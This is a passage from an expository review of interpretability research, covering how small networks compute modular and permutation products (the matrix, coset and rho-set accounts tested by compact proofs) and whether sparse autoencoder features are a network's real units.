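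Multiplication appeared to need a different algorithm, because Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies about equally. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which researchers list the numbers. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of a single fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

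For a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58, and four frequencies stood out. In the new order, 96.9% of the neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, while none did in the old order. The pattern appeared for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs for modulus 113. As with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, different labels revealed a simpler representation. The earlier measurements were still correct for the original labels.

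The reordering is good evidence that the network represents discrete logarithms, but Nguyen reports no ablations showing that it relies on them. The results also do not establish that the network uses the clock algorithm. A network using the pizza algorithm on discrete logarithms would also have a few key frequencies, and Nguyen does not report either of the measures that Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the two algorithms.

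### A deeper explanation or a coarser one

Later work has narrowed the clock account. Nanda and colleagues' formula describes the scores of some transformers with learned attention, but even in these, attention probably does less of the multiplying than in the clock account. Networks that can only add the two input vectors work differently, and many others do not arrange the numbers in circles.

Whether the approximate remainder theorem explains more than the clock and the pizza depends on what someone wants to predict. It covers both algorithms, so it is a coarser description for predicting which sums will be harder for a network or what freezing its attention will do. For example, a clock handles 10 + 4 as easily as 7 + 7, but a pizza does not.

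It does better at connecting different networks and tasks. Swaroop's square waves fit it well, since a weight that is either high or low marks membership of a set more clearly than a sine wave does. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a related family of tasks with a multidimensional version of the theorem. The original paper also aims to include networks that multiply permutations, but these are a harder case.

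A deeper explanation would also show why training produces these waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves for two-layer networks with small initial weights from statistics of the training data, such as how often each answer occurs with each input. In modular addition, adding 1 to an input shifts the answer by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. Each frequency therefore grows almost independently, and the fastest-growing one comes to dominate a neuron. The same method predicted which frequency would appear in networks trained on XOR. The remainder theorem describes what trained networks have in common, but it gives no comparable account of how training produces it.

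## Rival explanations of networks that multiply permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a third permutation. Small networks can learn to predict the third from the first two. Modular addition is the same kind of task, because both tasks use a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo.

Two teams trained networks of the same design to multiply permutations and disagreed about how the networks do it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets and compare those.

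### A three-card example

A king, a queen and a jack in a row can be written KQJ. Suppose *a* swaps the cards in the first two places and *b* swaps those in the last two. By convention, *ab* means "do *b*, then *a*". Doing *b* gives KJQ, and then doing *a* gives JKQ. The opposite order gives QJK, so the order matters, unlike in addition. Three cards have six permutations, and we can name each by what it does to KQJ.

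A subgroup is a set of permutations that contains every result of combining or undoing its members. KQJ (which changes nothing) and QKJ form a subgroup, because both leave the third card in place. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. This subgroup has two kinds of coset, depending on which permutation comes first. One kind sorts the six permutations by where the jack goes: {KQJ, QKJ}, {KJQ, QJK} and {JKQ, JQK}. The other sorts them by which card ends up third.

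A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The simplest one puts a 1 in row *j*, column *i* if the permutation moves the card in place *i* to place *j*, and 0s elsewhere. With slashes between rows, *a* becomes (0 1 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 1) and *b* becomes (1 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 1 0). Their product is (0 0 1 / 1 0 0 / 0 1 0), the matrix for JKQ.

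These matrices never change the vector (1, 1, 1), so they split into a constant part and a two-dimensional "standard" representation. Both parts are irreducible, meaning they cannot be split further. For five objects, the standard representation has four dimensions. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns +1 to even permutations, which are made from an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd ones.

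### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and gives a logit to each of the 120 possible answers. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, and it learned to answer the rest. On their account, it works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Its neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
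3. It scores each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes *c*. If *c* is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence for the general algorithm.

Traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only that part of the logits lowered the loss on unseen pairs by 70%. The same two representations, which need only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, accounted for almost all of the input weights and 94% of the output weights.

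The third line of evidence was that the neurons compute ρ(ab). Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were always off. The researchers recovered the standard matrices for *ab* almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Finally, in ablations, removing the part of the activations that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 that equal logits for all answers would give. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

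The explanation was weakest on how the neurons multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication neuron by neuron for the sign, where it involves only +1 and −1. They expected something similar for larger matrices and sketched how neurons might do it. The recovered matrices do not show that neurons work this way, because the researchers had first projected the activations onto the patterns that ρ(ab) can produce. This made a close match likely if the neurons carried enough of that information in any form. In the standard neurons, only 11.3% of the variance matched ρ(ab), while 76.7% matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone.

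### The coset account

Stander and colleagues rebuilt this setup and trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. A neuron's input is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on the left permutation and one that depends on the right. They plotted these numbers and found that each took only a few distinct values, and that permutations in the same coset of some subgroup shared a value.

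To test how general this was, they searched all 156 subgroups of the five-object group for the one whose cosets best fitted each neuron. They divided the variance within cosets by the neuron's total variance, a ratio that can exceed 1 because it adds up the variances of all the cosets. In one neuron, the ratio fell from 2.96 to less than 0.00001 between training steps 100,000 and 130,000. Across both sets of networks, more than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks, and the remaining two networks still scored 98% and 99%.

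The simplest case is a sign neuron. The even permutations form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its only other coset. Suppose the neuron takes the sign of the left permutation and subtracts the sign of the right one. ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

| Left | Right | Sum | Neuron's activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
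| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

If the neuron fires, the product is odd. If it does not fire, the product may be odd or even, because ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires for the odd products that the first one misses, so the two activations add up to 2 for odd products and 0 for even ones. The matrix account describes these neurons equally well. If *s* and *t* are the two signs, the total is |s − t|, and 1 − |s − t| equals s × t, so comparing cosets and multiplying matrices are the same computation for the sign.

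The other neurons use a less familiar method. In the three-card case, *ab* puts the king second if *b* moves the king to some place and *a* then moves the card in that place to second. A neuron can check this by giving the intermediate places first, second and third the values, say, 1, 0 and −1. It takes the value of the place from which *a* moves a card to second and subtracts the value of the place to which *b* moves the king. The result is zero only if the two places are the same. The table gives the results before ReLU for all nine combinations of card and final place, using the same *a* and *b* as before.

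| Final place | King | Queen | Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The zeros give the right answer, JKQ. The three neurons still active after ReLU rule out the queen in first or second place and the jack in second, leaving only JKQ. If each active neuron lowers the logits of the answers it rules out by the amount of its activation, JKQ loses nothing, QKJ and KJQ lose 1, and the other three lose 2. The network has found the product by elimination, without multiplying any matrices.

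### The same evidence under both accounts

Stander and colleagues reviewed the four lines of evidence for the matrix account. They argued that the correlation between logits and traces fits both accounts, because a network that counts the cosets that *ab* and *c* share will also produce logits that correlate with the trace. In the three-card example, the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) is the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same place. It is 3 for JKQ, 1 for QKJ, KJQ and JQK, and 0 for the other two. The trace explains 80% of the variance in the penalties above, although the neurons that produced them never multiplied a matrix. The 84.8% figure for the real network is therefore weak evidence that it multiplies matrices.

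The ablations also fit both accounts, because the weights that concentrate on particular representations also implement the coset comparisons, so removing them would break the network either way. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all the ablations, but they also found that performance depended on those weights.

They could not replicate the other two findings. Except for the sign, they found no evidence that the weights act as a look-up table for matrices or that the neurons multiply those matrices. They did find that the weights concentrate on a few irreducible representations, but attributed this to the cosets.

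The disagreement over the neurons is partly about what counts as computing ρ(ab). An entry of a permutation matrix is 1 if the permutation moves a certain card to a certain place, and the permutations that do so form a coset. A network that works out whether the product belongs to each of these cosets has worked out the matrix, whatever method it used. Finding ρ(ab) in the activations is therefore evidence that the network represents the product in this form, but not that it computed it by matrix multiplication.

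Stander and colleagues also had evidence that neurons take a single value on each coset, which the matrix account does not predict. The network seems to group neurons by coset as well. Output weights, which show which answers a neuron promotes, had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons tied to the same coset and about zero between neurons tied to different cosets of closely related subgroups.

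Chughtai and colleagues had seen a hint of this. When they plotted the input weights in two dimensions, the permutations clustered into cosets of a 12-element subgroup. But the subgroup changed from run to run, and the plotting method is partly random, so they could not tell whether the clusters meant anything.

The coset account was also incomplete. Stander and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain why each coset circuit used only one irreducible representation, even though most subgroups produce patterns that mix several.

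### Interventions on 128 networks

To test the coset account further, Stander and colleagues altered the 128 five-object networks in three ways. The left and right inputs use different kinds of coset, so exchanging their weights should destroy performance. Reversing the sign of one input should do the same, since the two values would no longer cancel for the right answer. Reversing both should be harmless because the values would still cancel. All three predictions were correct.

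Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2 instead of 0, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although changing a trained network's nonlinear function would normally be expected to do harm. The improvement fits the coset account, in which what matters is whether a neuron's input is zero. ReLU hides half of the nonzero cases, whereas with the absolute value a single sign neuron can detect every odd product. Stander and colleagues called the improvement a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict.

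Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that these tests cannot establish that a network uses the coset algorithm. They repeated the tests on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so the networks cannot use the coset algorithm. Every intervention still had the same kind of effect as in the original tests.

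| Change to the network | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Addition mod 53: accuracy | Addition mod 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange left and right weights | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

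They also had a simpler explanation for why switching to the absolute value lowers the loss. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in the circuits they found, the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving |x|/2. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident and lowers its loss. The effect is large enough to explain the drop. If the 119 wrong answers all trailed the right one by the same margin, doubling that margin would take the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

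The result weakens the evidence from interventions for the coset account, but it does not affect the direct observation that neurons take one value per coset. The evidence is weaker even if networks for prime moduli use the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues described, because Stander and colleagues' account concerned exact cosets of real subgroups, and the interventions cannot distinguish the two.

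### The structure both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues then looked at how the neurons relate to one another. For three cards, the standard representation acts on a plane, and its six matrices rearrange the corners of an equilateral triangle. For five objects, its matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for any set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange.

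They found that these vectors determine the neurons' weights. In the three-card example, I gave the intermediate places the values 1, 0 and −1 without saying where those values came from.

On the ρ-set account, each value is the dot product of a fixed vector, *u*, with one corner of the triangle. All neurons in a circuit share *u*, and there is one neuron (or a group acting as one) for every ordered pair of corners, which makes nine for three cards and 25 for five objects. The output weights come from the same corners, so each neuron most strongly lowers the scores of the answers it rules out.

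Because everything comes from one symmetrical set, the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair of inputs. In the example, the penalties are always 0 for the right answer and 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for the others. The coset account does not guarantee an equal lead, because it only requires the two values to cancel when the product is in the coset. Many choices of values would do that, and some of them would make other neurons barely fire when they should.

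The ρ-set account also connects the two earlier ones. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they are constant on cosets and use a single irreducible representation. Each earlier team had found one of these two properties. The corners of the triangle add up to zero, so the values do too, which removes the constant part that a coset pattern would otherwise contain.

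The ρ-set explanation also solved a puzzle from 2023. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with fewer dimensions more often, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another that also has four dimensions. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set, unlike ranking them by dimension, matches the order of how often networks learned them.

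### Turning an explanation into a proof

The earlier interventions had given the same results for different algorithms, so Wu and colleagues used another kind of test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced it for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a minimum for the network's accuracy from its weights. This minimum must be guaranteed even if the explanation is wrong.

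A program can always get the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs, but this takes no understanding. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it, the method assesses both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Wu and colleagues' program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
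2. It calculates the right answer's minimum lead over the wrong answers in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how much of that lead the differences between the real and idealised weights could remove at worst.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must get these right.

Suppose the idealised network's lead is 1.5. If the weight differences could reduce it by at most 1.0, the real network is certain to be right. If they could reduce it by 2.0, the program can't guarantee any of the real network's answers, although they may still all be right. On the ρ-set account, the lead is the same for all inputs, so the program only needs to run the idealised network once.

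Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, which averaged 100% accuracy. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The 0.75 seconds does not include finding each neuron's vectors. They ran that step several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee.

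The coset program guaranteed 0% for every network. Its idealised networks favoured the right answer, but the possible error was far larger than that answer's lead. The coset account doesn't specify the values or the output weights closely, so the program had to use the worst case for them. The account also leaves out the output bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit. Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias to give the account a better chance, but the guarantee was still 0%. They report getting no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons multiply, so it offers no obvious shortcut for checking that step.

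### What a failed proof means

The ρ-set program also guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45% did not fit their explanation (a different 45% from those with good guarantees). In some, *u* varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. Averaging over all the networks or testing individual neurons could easily have hidden these exceptions.

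A failed proof does not show that an explanation is false, however. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that were constant on cosets and used a single representation, even those with a guarantee of 0%. These two properties are not specific enough to determine the answer. The proof of a correct explanation can also fail if the program's assumptions are too pessimistic, and Wu and colleagues say that theirs may have been for cosets. About ten of the networks that seemed to fit the ρ-set account also fell short of a 95% guarantee.

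This problem is likely to get worse in larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of small, patternless errors as a main obstacle. A proof has to allow for the case where these errors all add up, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

A success is much stronger evidence, since the program could not have given a high guarantee with little compute unless the real weights were close to the idealised ones. It still covers only the property the program measures. Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful guarantees about the loss, so they have explained why these networks choose the right answer but not the networks' level of confidence.

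### Refuted or absorbed?

McCracken and colleagues write that the coset results refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. "Refuted" is too strong for the account as a whole, because the claim that networks organise their weights by irreducible representations has survived, and the ρ-set account depends on it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) cites all three studies together as reports of related features.

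Theoretical work also supports this part. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs and train on every pair. They proved that, from almost any random starting point, an idealised version of training leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where the two differ). The neuron's input and output weights also become aligned in the way Wu and colleagues had observed. This offers a reason for the pattern that Stander and colleagues could not explain, although their networks used ReLU and trained on only 40% of the pairs.

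In networks that fit the ρ-set account, each neuron adds one number from each input and discards the sum if it is negative, and the product comes from many such comparisons. Chughtai and colleagues were right about what these networks represent but, except for the sign, wrong that the neurons combine the two inputs by multiplying the matrices.

The coset account needed less correction, since the neurons do compare cosets, but the claim that it completely reverse engineered the networks was premature. The ρ-set account is also incomplete, and Wu and colleagues claim it for only roughly half of their networks. The rest also answer correctly and have neurons that follow cosets and single representations, but how those neurons work together is still unknown. Among networks trained on the even permutations of five objects, 78% deviated from the ρ-set account.

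## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers could explain the permutation networks neuron by neuron because each neuron has one function, but many neurons in language models seem to have several. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They looked for clearer units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

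### Superposition and the dictionary

Researchers expected clearer units to exist because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.50, 0.87) and (−0.50, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the vector is (0.50, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5, half the true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the vector is zero.

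Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. It would also explain polysemantic neurons, since the first dimension in this example changes with all three features.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength zᵢ for each dictionary entry, setting negative strengths to zero. Its decoder then adds up the entries' directions dᵢ, each of length one, in proportion to those strengths:

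x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A newer design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries, such as 32.

If a network stores sparse features in overlapping directions, finding those directions should make it possible to reconstruct its activations efficiently. This is the main argument for treating the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as the network's own units, and researchers usually call these entries "features". Showing that people can understand what activates an entry is different from showing that changing the entry changes the network's behaviour to match, and neither implies that the entries are the units the network computes with.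 Only that last claim would justify using a dictionary as a list of everything a model represents.

Bricken and colleagues had good evidence for the first two claims. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One entry responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's output, so this effect is independent evidence that the entry matters to the model.

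Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are real parts of the network, and thought they might be only a convenient way to describe it. But when they trained a second transformer from a different random start, they found a feature for Arabic script whose activations closely matched those of the Arabic feature in the first transformer (a correlation of 0.91).

### Dictionaries for random networks

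An entry can be easy to describe because of patterns in the text, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
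- a copy with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar copy that kept the trained vectors for individual tokens
- the model as it was before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred

A large language model was used to score each feature. It read text that strongly activated the feature and wrote a description. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

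In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The dictionaries also often reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well. The scores differed more in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers this way.

Entries from the trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, such as one that responded to the word "tasks". Such an entry is easy to describe, but it requires only that the network keep different words distinguishable. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and one in the largest model responded to phrases about economic development.

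Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions, a layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, so the directions change but the same few features stay active. The second is that random networks themselves make activations sparser. In small simulations, passing data through an untrained fully connected network made the data easier to reconstruct from a few entries. They found some support for both and did not settle which matters more.

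These results undercut the inference that readable entries are units of computation. The entries are readable, but a high score is not evidence that the network learned anything. The results do not affect the ablation of the Arabic entry, because it measured the entry's effect on a trained model's predictions. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries for trained models fail to capture learned features. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. This makes sense if random networks can only pass on what is already in the input, since a word is in the input but a network has to compute that a knight is attacking two pieces.

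*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Each entry started in a random direction, and its cosine similarity with that direction was kept at 0.8 or above during training. On activations from Gemma-2 2B, these restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of causal editing, which involves trying to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

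The editing result also weakens some of the evidence about behaviour. The test learns which of 73,728 entries to change, so it may find a combination that works in many different dictionaries. However, the restricted entries were not entirely random, because training could still turn them. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a restricted entry can turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its start. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the share of variance the dictionary explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training therefore improves the directions, but the usual scores measure that improvement poorly.

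Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not as a judgement of the method itself.

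### Different seeds, different entries

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different features, which suggests that these features are not the network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired up features from the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features in Pythia-160M and only 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

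Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Most features should turn up again after enough runs if each run finds a different part of one long list, but the unmatched share was falling slowly as runs were added. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another dictionary responded to fragments of words.

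Instability depends on the autoencoder's design. Agreement was higher among autoencoders trained with the activity penalty than among TopK ones, and it was lower for larger dictionaries. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

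In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 dictionary entries, on one layer of GPT-2. An entry reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but many entries reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and this study compared only the decoder directions.

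Removing the stable entries did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones. The unstable entries were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable entry to make the comparison fairer. Descriptions of the unstable entries were also more likely to mention fragments of words (38.9%, against 11.3% for stable entries).

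As a group, however, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the network has some structure there, but that the training objective does not single out one way of dividing it up. This narrows the objection and makes the stable entries better candidates for the network's units than the 30% figure suggests. Reappearing in every run still does not prove that they are those units, because every run has the same biases.

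### Absorbed features

One of those biases can make an entry inactive where its description says it should be active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an entry for Gemma-2-2B that seems to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. Yet it is inactive on the word "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter.

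A more specific entry for "short" supplies the S signal instead. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main entry's), but it is about five times as active as the main entry, so it supplies a similar amount of the signal. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the entry that points in the S direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

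The activity penalty favours this arrangement, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the letter and one for the word. Using a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The general S entry can then stay inactive on "short" and still activate on other words that start with S.

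Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the dictionary's size or the number of active entries did not solve the problem.

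This is stronger evidence against treating the dictionary entries as the network's units than seed instability is. In the artificial case, the true features were sparse directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, but the training objective still favoured a different solution. Entries can also split in other ways. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first and broke an "Einstein" entry into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes such results to mean that some superposition remains in the dictionary.

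Work in 2026 has mostly tried to explain or prevent the problem. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when it is cheaper to merge related features. Suppose k of them are active at once, each differing from their shared direction by α. Using only the shared direction leaves a squared error of kα² and costs λ for one active entry. Using k separate entries leaves no error but costs kλ. Merging is cheaper when

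λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three features with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Here a general entry replaces the specific ones, whereas the reverse happened with "short". Both result from the pressure to use fewer entries.

According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies with artificial data have generally found that ordinary dictionaries recover the right features in favourable conditions but fail in specific ways when the features form a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy, so that general and specific entries can coexist.

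*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoder latents active on more than half of all tokens reflect real signals in the model, such as a token's position in the text. Researchers had suspected that these latents were artifacts of training.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Dictionary entries could be useful even if they are not the network's units. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to compare probes trained on the entries with ordinary probes trained directly on activations. They expected the entries to help most when training examples were few, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test examples.

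For each dataset with few or unbalanced examples, one study picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then with probes trained on sparse autoencoder features added to the choices. The addition brought no meaningful improvement on average. In direct comparisons, the autoencoder probes did no better with mislabelled examples and often did worse on unfamiliar ones. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 in French, where guessing would score 0.5.

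How often the dictionary probes won depended heavily on the quality of the baseline. Probes that used dictionary entries from only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the dictionary probes use entries from the whole prompt raised their share of wins to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their results therefore show limits to the usefulness of dictionaries, but they don't show that the entries are wrong.

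Sparse autoencoder features also performed poorly at steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma-2 models bring a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made it 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept, which needs only a small labelled dataset. That method also beat them at detecting concepts.

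Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the problem was partly the choice of entries. AxBench relied on descriptions that a language model had written from the text that activates each entry, but an entry that detects baseball may not make the model talk about it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched entries to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept only those that had enough effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each. Their entries came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. They also kept only the 50 best matches, which limited the test to concepts the dictionary handles well. Some entries therefore steer well, but a dictionary may not contain a good one for every concept a user wants.

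### A withdrawn attribution

Researchers also try to find which parts of a network activate a feature, and the choice of ablation matters as much for this as it does for circuits. In a 2026 forum post, a hobbyist described a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that is active when a word or phrase repeats, as at the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." Zero-ablating one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the hobbyist drafted an explanation in which that head drives the feature. Mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7%, so the hobbyist abandoned the explanation.

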